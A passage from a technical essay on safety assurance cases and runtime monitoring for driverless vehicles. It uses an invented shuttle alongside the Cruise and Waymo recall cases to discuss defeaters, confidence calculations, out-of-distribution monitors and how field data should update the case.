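*Defeater Cards* (2026) warns against defeaters that inflate confidence in this way and proposes a standard record for each doubt. The engineers write down why they included it, what they assumed when they judged it, and how badly it could damage the argument. The reason matters most when they dismiss a doubt. If they dismiss the hill because of a road survey, for example, the card has to identify the survey so that a later reviewer can reopen the question when the operator changes the route. The format cannot stop a team from filling in 15 trivial cards, but a reviewer can sort the cards by severity and start with the most severe.

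### Checking the argument with a logic program

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, by Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, describes software that searches an Assurance 2.0 case for flaws in its meaning. For every statement, the engineers enter an object, a property and an environment. Claim 1.3 would have the object "shuttle", the property "stops within nine metres" and the environment "the route". The software then translates the case into logical rules, such as:

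claim 1 holds if claims 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 hold and no defeater of claim 1 holds.

Each piece of evidence becomes a fact, and the top claim becomes a question. A program called s(CASP) works backwards from the question through the rules to the facts. If it can derive the claim, it prints the chain of reasons. If it can't, the engineers use it to derive the opposite and find out why the claim failed, for example because of an open defeater.

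Murugesan and colleagues define six checks:

| Check | A flaw it could find in the shuttle's case |
|---|---|
| Justification | Claim 1.2 has no evidence, or a defeater against it is still open. |
| Use of theories | The engineers applied the theory of stopping distances without giving the slope. |
| Consistency | One statement calls the rain sensor reliable and another calls it unreliable. |
| Adequacy | A rule demands dry and wet brake tests, but the case contains only a dry one. |
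| Completeness | Nine of the ten shuttles have a brake test and the tenth does not. |
| Compatibility of theories | One theory assumes a safety driver on board and another assumes an empty vehicle. |

They demonstrate the checks on a case for ArduCopter, an open-source autopilot for drones. The completeness check, for instance, shows that the case lacks a statement that the security assessment is complete. A person could easily miss such a gap in a large case. Engineers can also rerun the checks after every change.

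The program cannot check whether the evidence is true or whether the engineers entered the right words. Suppose the brake tests took place on a dry track, but a rule requires a wet test. The program finds the flaw if the engineers enter "dry track" as the environment, but may miss it if they enter "test track". People also have to write the rules for adequacy and consistency, which takes knowledge of the field.

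Unrecorded doubts are a more serious limitation. The program treats anything it cannot derive as false. This is cautious for evidence, because a missing test counts as missing support, but incautious for defeaters, because the program assumes that a doubt nobody entered doesn't exist. The shuttle's case would therefore pass the justification check until somebody entered the doubt about the hill.

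Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from people who write and evaluate assurance cases in aviation and nuclear power. The feedback suggests the software is usable, but does not show how many otherwise missed flaws it helps reviewers find.

### Letting language models draft the case

Entering an object, a property and an environment for every statement is tedious, so Murugesan and colleagues added language models that extract them from the text. They describe this support as limited. An extraction error could cause all six checks to miss a flaw, for example if a model shortened "dry track" to "track" in every statement.

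Letting a language model write the argument itself is riskier. The model can produce a plausible sentence for every box in the diagram, whether or not the evidence exists. This deprives reviewers of one of the usual signs that the authors did not understand a step, their failure to explain it. In the robot tests by Hodge and colleagues, for example, one "triggering condition" was really a gap narrower than the robot. ScenicProver also generates the text of a case, but from contracts, proofs and test results, so a reviewer can trace each line to its source.

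For the shuttle, a language model would be safer as a critic of the assurance case than as its author. The engineers can dismiss a bad defeater in a few minutes, but they may never notice an invented justification. They could test how well the model finds flaws by planting known ones in a copy of the case and counting how many it reports.

### Putting a number on doubt

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* that a defeater without a number either refutes a claim or leaves it unchanged. But many doubts should only lower confidence in a claim. If the shuttle's developers suspect that 1% of the labels in a test set are unreliable, they should trust the test result a little less rather than discard it.

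Subjective logic is a method for calculating with such doubts. It divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With *r* successes and *s* failures, they are

belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

The expected success rate is normally the belief plus half of the uncertainty. A lower limit comes from the corresponding probability distribution, which narrows as the uncertainty shrinks.

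*Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) applies the method to a neural network that recognises traffic signs. It distinguishes doubts about the network, the data, and how well the engineers understood the task. The network's measured recall, the share of signs it finds, is 98%. A Fraunhofer blog post about the paper, *machine learning metrics as indicator for AI safety*, gives a conservative estimate of 96%, which falls to about 95% when it includes the network's calibration (how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right).

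Doubts about the data can have a much larger effect than the number of tests suggests. Suppose the shuttle's detector has to find at least 98% of pedestrians, and finds 9,950 of the 10,000 in a test set. The developers have a 1% doubt about the labels and another 1% doubt about whether the images represent the street. They multiply belief and disbelief by 0.99 for each doubt and count the remainder as uncertainty:

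| | Expected recall | Lower limit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Test result alone | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| With both doubts | 98.5% | about 95% |

The average still meets the target, but the lower limit no longer does. With these two doubts, the result is about as uncertain as a test with fewer than 100 pedestrians. Ten times as many images from the same source would barely change that, so the developers should check the labels and film more of the street. Both 1% figures are judgements, and the developers have to defend them in the assurance case.

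Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, extend the method from single measurements to a whole argument. They ask how likely the assumptions are to hold, whether the system is safe if they do, and whether it is still safe if they don't. In their example, a car has to recognise construction signs:

| Part of the argument | Basis | Expected probability | Lower limit |
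|---|---|---|---|
| The camera works within its limits | expert judgement | 91.1% | 78% |
| The network then recognises the signs | 500 of 510 signs | 97.9% | 96.4% |
| The car copes if the camera does not | no information | 50% | 2.5% |
| The safety requirements are met | combination of the above | 98% | 89.6% |

The gap between 98% and 89.6% in the last row gives a useful warning that nobody knows what the car does when the camera fails. The 98% itself is hard to accept. Ordinary probability theory, applied to the expected values in the table, gives

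0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5 ≈ 93.6%

The difference seems to arise because the method fills in missing information about camera failures in a way that favours the claim. A reviewer who saw only the final number would not know that it depends on this choice. Herd, Zacchi and Burton themselves warn, citing a study by Graydon and Holloway, that no formalism can by itself guarantee the confidence it computes.

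The shuttle's engineers can use such calculations to find which doubt matters most. They should not put the resulting percentage in the top claim, because it would mix a measured failure rate with the experts' opinion of their own assumptions.

### Waymo's approach

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how Waymo, an American company that operates driverless taxis, decides whether a vehicle is ready. The guiding principle is to avoid unreasonable risk. After approving a vehicle, Waymo monitors whether it still meets the measures used to approve it.

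Waymo turned this into an approach to safety cases in 2023. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) summarises the approach as layered, dynamic and credible. The layers separate hazards by their source:

| Layer | What it would cover for the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Architecture | a brake or a camera that breaks |
| Behaviour | driving too fast past parked vans |
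| Operation in service | a depot that sends out a shuttle with a dirty lens |

The approach is dynamic because Waymo keeps reassessing safety. It treats safety as a property that emerges during development, then judges before launch whether the predicted safety is good enough, and afterwards gains confidence from experience in service. Waymo's Case Credibility Assessment examines whether the claims, arguments and evidence are reasonable and trustworthy.

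This assessment has a similar purpose to the search for defeaters. Good records of the counter-arguments and Waymo's answers matter a great deal, because they would let an outside assessor check whether anyone raised the obvious objections. A description of the approach cannot show how good those records are. It is evidence that Waymo has a process for questioning its case, but not that the process found the flaws in the case for a particular city.

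### An assessor's questions

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues quote two conditions from UL 4600 for a valid argument: every claim has evidence, and the evidence is factual, objective data. The shuttle's case could meet both and still be misleading, so an assessor has to ask further questions. Asking them in the order below saves work, because there is no point in checking the evidence for a claim that no result could refute.

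| Question | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| 1. What result would show that the top claim is false? | Nobody can name one. |
| 2. When did the engineers choose the scenarios and the test oracle? | The dates are later than the first results, or failed runs are missing. |
| 3. Has the ODD changed since testing began? | A new limit removes failed tests from the case, but not the situation from the street. |
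| 4. Does each result concern the claim above it? | The evidence is about a neighbouring claim. |
| 5. Could all the sub-claims be true and the claim still be false? | The assessor finds an example, such as a hill. |
| 6. What has changed since the engineers collected the evidence? | The design or the street no longer matches an assumption. |
| 7. Which doubts did the engineers dismiss, and why? | The list contains only easy doubts, or the reasons are missing. |
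| 8. How much depends on judgement? | A small change in one estimate reverses the conclusion. |

Choosing which tests to count after seeing the results can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose the shuttle fails 30 of 3,000 runs, and the engineers then remove those 30 as "unrealistic". The other 2,970 runs contain no failures, which seems to show a failure rate of at most 0.1%, although the shuttle failed in 1% of the original runs. Some of the 30 scenarios may have been impossible, and the engineers can remove those if they apply the same criterion to the runs that passed and list everything they remove.

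Narrowing the ODD is often the right response to a failed test. If the shuttle cannot cope with heavy rain, the operator can suspend the service in those conditions, provided the shuttle detects the rain and has a safe place to stop. Limiting the ODD to pedestrians in light coats would not help, because the operator cannot control what pedestrians wear. The assessor should therefore ask how the operator will enforce each new limit.

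Evidence that supports a similar claim instead of the intended one is harder to notice, because the evidence itself may be good. The detector's 99.5% recall is the share of labelled pedestrians it finds. If the detector misses someone half hidden behind a van, and the people who labelled the images missed that person too, the error is not counted. The figure therefore supports the claim that the detector finds pedestrians whom people can easily see in a photograph, which is not quite the claim the shuttle's case needs.

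The Boeing 737 MAX shows why the sixth question matters. Its MCAS function pushes the nose down in certain manoeuvres. In Rushby's account, written while the investigations were still under way, Boeing originally let MCAS act only if both the angle of the airflow and the forces on the aircraft exceeded set limits. It later extended MCAS to gentler manoeuvres and dropped the condition on forces. A single faulty sensor could then trigger it in routine flight, and this apparently happened in two fatal crashes. As far as Rushby knew, the software did what its requirements specified. These changes would have invalidated an argument that MCAS was harmless because it rarely acted.

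### Do assurance cases invite confirmation bias?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Critics see a risk of it in assurance cases because the developer usually writes the case, wants the system approved, and starts from the conclusion that it is safe. The outline of the shuttle's argument has a place for evidence under each claim but none for failed runs, so an author can complete it without mentioning any failures. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) reports the related criticism that safety cases give a false sense of assurance because an adequate case is very difficult to write and review.

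Defenders reply that the alternatives are as bad or worse in this respect. Safety cases emerged after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s, when people questioned whether fixed rules encouraged developers to assess their systems thoroughly. A developer can also tick every box on a checklist and believe the system is safe. A reviewer can at least see the step in a written argument that leaves out the hill.

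Other researchers accept the criticism and change the method. Assurance 2.0 makes the search for defeaters part of writing the case. Ayoub and colleagues, as summarised by Herd and Burton, have assessors rate both how sufficient and how insufficient each part of an argument is. In 2011, Hawkins and colleagues proposed separating the argument that a system is safe from the argument that its evidence deserves confidence, so that writers can set out doubts separately.

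These changes make it harder to leave out doubts by accident. They help less when an author does not want to find any, because the author can choose which defeaters to write down. Who looks for the flaws therefore seems to matter more than which notation they use. The shuttle's operator could have an outside team write the counter-case and give that team access to the failed runs.

The evidence on both sides is mainly arguments and past experience, which cannot show how much any of these remedies helps. To measure that, researchers could plant ten flaws in the shuttle's case, including the hill and the missing runs, and give it to two groups of assessors. One group would review the case in the usual way, while the other would first write down its own reasons for thinking the shuttle unsafe, before reading the argument. If both groups missed the same flaws, searching for defeaters would add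 work but little benefit.

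## Checking the model and the claims in operation

The safety case for the invented shuttle assumes that its rain sensor recognises every wet road, that its detector is no slower on the street than in the tests, and that no new kind of traffic has appeared since the engineers made their recordings. Any of these assumptions can become false after the service starts. The engineers can turn each one into a check with a measured quantity and a response:

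| Assumption | Check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The rain sensor recognises every wet road. | Compare it with a second sensor. | Drive at 5 m/s if either reports rain. |
| Braking starts in time. | Measure the delay in recordings of real encounters. | Lower the speed limit if delays grow. |
| Friction stays above the assumed minimum. | Make one hard stop each morning without passengers. | Lower the speed limit for the day. |
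| The environment model includes every common road user. | Count the encounters that fit no known type. | Extend the model and run new tests. |

The rain check has to work within seconds, while a new type of road user may take weeks to show up in the counts.

### Leaving the ODD

The simplest monitor compares current conditions with the limits of the ODD. For this task, Jha and colleagues endorse monitors that have their own sensors and conventional software. Such a monitor misses dangerous conditions for which nobody set a limit, and it can't be more accurate than its sensors.

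The shuttle has 5% of its encounters in heavy rain or before the road has dried. If the rain sensor misses these conditions one time in 20, then 0.25% of all encounters happen at 8 m/s when the shuttle should be driving at 5 m/s. With 0.02 encounters per km, and assuming that the shuttle fails in all of these cases, the risk sum grows by

0.02 × 0.0025 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ collisions per km

That is more than the simulated tests' upper limit of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for dry road and heavy rain together. Both figures are far above the top claim's allowance of one collision per 3.85 million km, or 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ per km. Even if this fault accounted for the whole allowance, the sensor could miss at most one wet encounter in 3,850.

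A second sensor with the same miss rate would reduce the misses to one in 400 if the two failed independently. But once the rain stops, two rain sensors will both report dry weather while the road is still wet. The engineers could make 5 m/s the default speed and let the shuttle go faster only when the sensor reports a dry road. That protects against a sensor that stops reporting, but not against one that wrongly reports a dry road.

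A monitor must also trigger a safe response, and stopping is not always harmless. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo's driverless taxis stopped and blocked other cars in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out the traffic lights. A check designed for one vehicle may not account for many vehicles stopping at once.

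### Unfamiliar inputs

A vehicle can stay inside its ODD and still encounter something its neural network has not learned. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a network that reads traffic signs in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have too few examples in the training data. The network may also fail to learn a European sign because of how developers set up the training. An ODD monitor would not detect either problem.

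Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs that differ from the network's training data. Sometimes the whole distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the correct answer for each input, p(y|x), does not. This is called covariate shift, and it happens when a network trained on daytime images is used at night. A loose camera mounting or heavier rain than the designers expected can also cause it.

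One popular method trains a second network to compress each image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. The reconstruction is usually poor if the image doesn't resemble the training data, so a large difference between the image and its reconstruction serves as a warning. Jha and colleagues consider such methods prudent but do not think they contribute much to assurance, because changes to a few pixels can often defeat them. The method may also miss the shuttle's errors on ordinary images. A street with a dark van is a common scene, so the second network may reconstruct it well, including a person's dark coat, even when the detector misses the person.

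False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. Suppose it flags 90% of unfamiliar encounters and 5% of familiar ones. The engineers estimate that about five of the next 1,000 encounters will be unfamiliar. The monitor would flag four or five of these and about 50 of the others, so only one alarm in 12 would be genuine. This is acceptable if the shuttle only has to slow down, because it would slow down unnecessarily about once every 1,000 km. However, the camera also takes ten frames per second between encounters. If the monitor raised a false alarm in one frame in 10,000, the shuttle would slow down about every 17 minutes.

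Hodge and colleagues review such techniques but do not test any on a vehicle. They expect developers to plan what happens after an alarm, including how to respond immediately, assess the impact and fix the cause.

### Confidence based on hazard analysis

A detector's own uncertainty estimate may not account for fog or a wet road. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, add these conditions to the estimate. Their example is a car that parks itself and might hit a pedestrian hidden behind an object. The method has four steps:

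1. Engineers list the abilities the car needs and the conditions that affect each one. Detecting an obstacle, for instance, depends on the weather, the angle of the sun and the lighting.
2. They trace the hazard back to measurable conditions in a fault tree and set limits. Heavy rain starts at 7.7 mm an hour.
3. They convert the fault tree into a Bayesian network and add the completeness of the training data, the adequacy of the tests and the detector's uncertainty. To estimate that uncertainty, they run the detector repeatedly with some of its units randomly switched off and see how much its answers vary.
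4. During the drive, the car enters the current weather, road type and speed, and the network calculates a confidence score.

The score can therefore fall in fog even if the detector's outputs do not vary. It does not account for conditions missing from the hazard analysis. It also depends on the shuttle's sensors, so it would stay high if the rain sensor wrongly reported a dry road.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the method in a driving simulator by changing the weather and calculating the score as the car drove. This shows that the score can be calculated during a drive, but they report no detection or false-alarm rates. Before using the score to slow a vehicle, engineers would need to know how often a low score precedes a mistake. The measure of data completeness is also weak. It is the share of samples that show relevant scenarios, so a thousand copies of one image of a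 hidden pedestrian would count as 100% complete.

The method can also use simulated drives to adjust the limits of the ODD. In the published example, one rule puts speeds above about 44 km/h outside the ODD, while another puts speeds above about 57 km/h back inside it if the rain stays below a certain level. Speeding up from 50 to 60 km/h does not make a car safer, so the rules probably reflect the particular drives in the data. An engineer should use the causal model to check every limit that a program proposes.

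### Predicting what the sensors will report

Perception software usually builds the runtime world model from sensor data. In the model-centred assurance of Jha and colleagues, the model instead predicts each sensor's next reading, and the sensor returns the difference, called the prediction error. A small error leads to a small update of the model. A large error counts as a surprise, which can mean that a sensor is faulty, the model is wrong or something unexpected has happened on the road. This approach is called predictive processing, and many researchers believe that human perception works similarly.

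A slower layer of software reasons about each surprise and chooses a response:

- It can ignore the sensor for a moment, for example when reflections confuse a radar.
- It can change the model, for example when several sensors show that a pedestrian has stepped out.
- It can change the vehicle's situation, for example by moving into the shade of a truck when the sun dazzles the cameras.

The approach addresses what went wrong in the Uber crash, where the software stopped using the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. A model that predicts from its previous state would keep those positions and treat the new classification as an error to explain.

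The slower layer can also add "ghosts", which are objects that might be present but out of sight. The shuttle's model would contain a possible pedestrian behind every parked van, and the planning software would choose a speed that is safe whether or not someone is there. On a street lined with vans, the shuttle would therefore drive slowly most of the time.

The assurance argument has to show that the model is safe to act on when prediction errors are small. The argument fails if the system's perception is consistently wrong. Jha and colleagues imagine a car that can't detect red cars. It predicts no red cars and its sensors detect none, so the prediction error stays small until it hits one. The error would also stay small if the shuttle's detector consistently missed people in dark coats, unless another kind of sensor detected them.

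Developers have to remove such faults before deployment. Jha and colleagues suggest a few million miles of simulated driving, in which testers compare the simulated world with the system's model of it. About 60 representative encounters would probably reveal a blindness that affected one encounter in 20, but a blindness that affected one in 60,000 would be as hard to find as any other rare failure.

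The argument also has to show that the system responds safely to surprises. Jha and colleagues claim that the slower layer only makes the model more cautious. This is true of ghosts, but not of another of their examples, in which a camera reports a bicycle on a motorway. Because bicycles are not allowed there, the slower layer infers that the camera is seeing a picture of one on the back of a van. If a cyclist had strayed onto the motorway, the same inference would wrongly put a van in the model instead of the cyclist.

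The 2020 paper is purely conceptual, although it announces a case study. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby still presented predictive processing as something engineers could try. Engineers most need to measure how often the system registers surprise when it should, and Jha and colleagues propose injecting faults in simulation to measure this. The shuttle's engineers could delete pedestrians from the detector's output in 1,000 runs and count how often the disagreement with a radar raises an alarm.

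### Systems that steer directly from sensor data

Some driving systems use one neural network to turn camera images into steering and braking commands. Such a network may have no internal variable that an engineer can identify as "pedestrian", so it lacks the readable model that model-centred assurance requires.

A network could predict the next camera image and compare it with the real one, but the prediction error would not distinguish changes that matter from those that don't. A moving shadow may change more pixels than a child's head appearing above a car bonnet.

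Developers can add a monitor with its own readable model. Jha and colleagues point out that if conventional software builds this model, it will probably be less accurate than the main system and cause false alarms, while if machine learning builds it, the monitor needs as much assurance as the system it checks. The monitor and the main system can also work against each other. For example, a lane-keeping monitor might steer back towards a cyclist when the main system was giving the cyclist extra room.

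Simple guards and ODD monitors are still useful for these systems because they do a different job from the main network. The rest of the safety case depends more on tests of the whole vehicle, which have the limits already described.

### Two driverless cars that should have stayed still

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. According to the recall report that Cruise filed that November, the taxi's software had misclassified the crash as a side collision and responded by moving out of traffic.

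Pulling over is usually a sensible response to a crash because a car stopped in traffic can cause another one. Here it made the injuries worse because the response did not allow for a person under the car. Predictive processing could, in principle, help. If the runtime world model contains a pedestrian just before an impact and the sensors then lose her, her disappearance is a surprise that the system must explain before the car moves. The shuttle's safety case also needs a claim about people under the vehicle, since nobody on board can look underneath.

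Waymo's cars had a similar problem with school buses. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explains why some of its cars stopped or slowed down for a bus and then drove past it. The cars had a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. With this method, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus and should move on.

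| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| mid-September | Waymo deploys the new software widely. |
| 22 September | Field monitoring picks up the first known case. |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such cases and find the cause. |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides on an urgent software fix. |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix after "successful validation". |
| 10 December | Waymo reports a recall of 3,067 vehicles. |

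Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour and of no collisions. Its monitoring worked in that it found a case without relying on a citation, but 56 days passed between that case and the end of the installation. NHTSA put the fleet's mileage at about two million miles a week, so the cars may have driven up to 16 million miles in that time.

The fix did not end the violations. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigators, describes one in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. A Waymo car without passengers stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

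This error created the same hazard as the one in the recall report but had a different cause. A test of the software alone would have missed it if the simulated assistant always answered correctly. A safer design would have let the car drive on only if its own sensors also showed that the signals were off.

The school district had asked Waymo not to operate at pick-up and drop-off times, and in November an NHTSA official asked whether the company had agreed (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). A district spokesperson said Waymo had refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. In assurance terms, the district was asking for a narrower ODD, which Waymo could easily have enforced by time of day while it checked whether the fix worked.

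In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the fix was adequate. It found that most of the incidents under review had happened after Waymo said the installation was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). That may mean later changes worked, but citations cover only the violations that somebody records and pursues.

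### From field data to new tests

Suppose a company starts renting out electric scooters on the invented shuttle's street. Over the next 90 days, one shuttle drives 18,000 km and has 360 encounters, nine of them with scooter riders, a type the engineers had never recorded. They had estimated that unrecorded types would make up 0.5% of encounters, or about two in 360. Nine is far too many to be chance, so the estimate no longer holds.

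They add scooters with speeds of up to 5 m/s to the environment model and derive scenarios in which a rider comes out from between two vans. The claim about pedestrians stays as it is, but the assurance case needs a new claim about riders. Until the tests support that claim, the operator should lower the speed limit beside parked vehicles or suspend the service.

The shuttle's log is not enough for this work, because it may omit people the detector missed. In Austin, cameras on the buses recorded the violations. The shuttle's operator could invite reports from residents and have people review a random sample of raw video.

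After a change, the engineers have to decide which evidence is still valid:

| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the detector | detection delays, misses and the check of simulated against filmed pedestrians | brake tests |
| New method for predicting road users | every scenario in which the shuttle waits, gives way or moves off | brake tests and detector scores on stored images |
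| New tyres | brake tests and stopping distances | detector scores on stored images |
| Scooters on the street | the estimate of unseen types and the detector tests for riders | tests with pedestrians |

Waymo's August release shows why the second row is so broad. An existing feature for priority vehicles became dangerous when the prediction method changed, although a test of that method alone could have shown an improvement. Engineers should repeat scenarios for every behaviour that uses the changed component's output, and add each field failure to the scenario set. These repeated runs check for old faults, but estimating a failure rate requires new runs drawn at random.

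### Tools for continuous assurance cases

In a large case, it is slow to work out by hand which claims a change affects. Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024) automate this for the self-parking car in *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*. They write the argument as logical rules, and the Evidential Tool Bus runs the tools that supply the evidence. One of these tools uses a simulator to search for scenarios in which the car fails.

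When the requirements change, the program finds every claim that depends on them. It always renews the claims about the requirements, but it repeats the work on components such as the object detector only if the renewed specifications differ from the old ones. This could save the shuttle's engineers a lot of unnecessary testing.

People still have to write the rules, and Sorokin and colleagues do not prove that individual claims are valid. For instance, they do not establish how likely the search tool is to have missed a failure. A missing dependency is just as serious. If the rules did not link the behaviour at school buses to the prediction method, the program would not repeat the school-bus scenarios after a change to that method.

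In *A vision for the dynamic safety assurance of ML-enabled autonomous driving systems*, Belle, Hemmati and Lethbridge (2023) want the assurance case to update itself while the vehicle is driving. They argue that existing notations cannot properly represent monitors or arguments that change during operation, and propose extending GSN. If confidence fell below a threshold, the vehicle could pull over or collect data to help reprogram its learned model.

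This is a position paper, and its proposals should be applied with care. Pulling over was the wrong response in the Cruise case. Reprogramming the model in service would also replace the software the engineers tested, so the existing evidence might no longer apply. Automatic updates to the confidence in the shuttle's assurance case could be safe, but a change to the detector should go through the tests in the table above.

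### What crash data from driverless fleets show

Waymo's fleet had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, far more than the shuttle's operator could ever drive. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports the company's claim that its cars reduce accidents involving pedestrians by 92%. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of crashes and on which human drivers are used for comparison. Two crashes where human drivers would have had 25 would give a reduction of 92%, but the lower limit of the 95% interval would be 71%. With 20 crashes where human drivers would have had 250, the lower limit would be about 88%.

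Even 100 million miles is too short a distance to estimate the rate of fatal crashes reliably. A fleet no safer than American drivers would have about one chance in three of driving that far without a fatal crash. Fleet data also combine many software versions, so a good average over several years is weak evidence of how safe a month-old release is.

The school-bus cases also show that crash data alone can miss a fault, since Waymo's recall report lists no collisions from the behaviour. Waymo says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, and cites more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin. But there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so a fair comparison needs the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus.

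Individual crashes can be more informative about a scenario. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit and slightly injured a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

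With the invented shuttle's braking values for a dry road, the same drop in speed would occur if the child appeared about 7.5 metres ahead. The shuttle's claim excludes anyone closer than nine metres, so this case needs a separate argument. Waymo's comparison also assumes that the attentive driver was travelling at the same speed when the child appeared. At 5 m/s, the shuttle would have stopped about three metres short of her. NHTSA is investigating how the car is meant to behave near schools, including its adherence to speed limits.

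These figures do not show whether Waymo's scenario tests predicted its results on the road, because that requires comparing the results with predictions made before deployment. The school-bus fix is a rare public example of such a comparison. The fix passed validation but violations continued, although at least one involved a human error that the validation may not have covered.

The shuttle's engineers could make the comparison possible by publishing their predicted failure rates before launch. Suppose they predict that the shuttle will fail to stop in time in at most 0.1% of encounters. Ten shuttles would have 3,000 encounters in 75 days, so they should fail at most about three times. If they failed ten times, the prediction would almost certainly be wrong, even if every pedestrian had stepped back and there had been no crashes.
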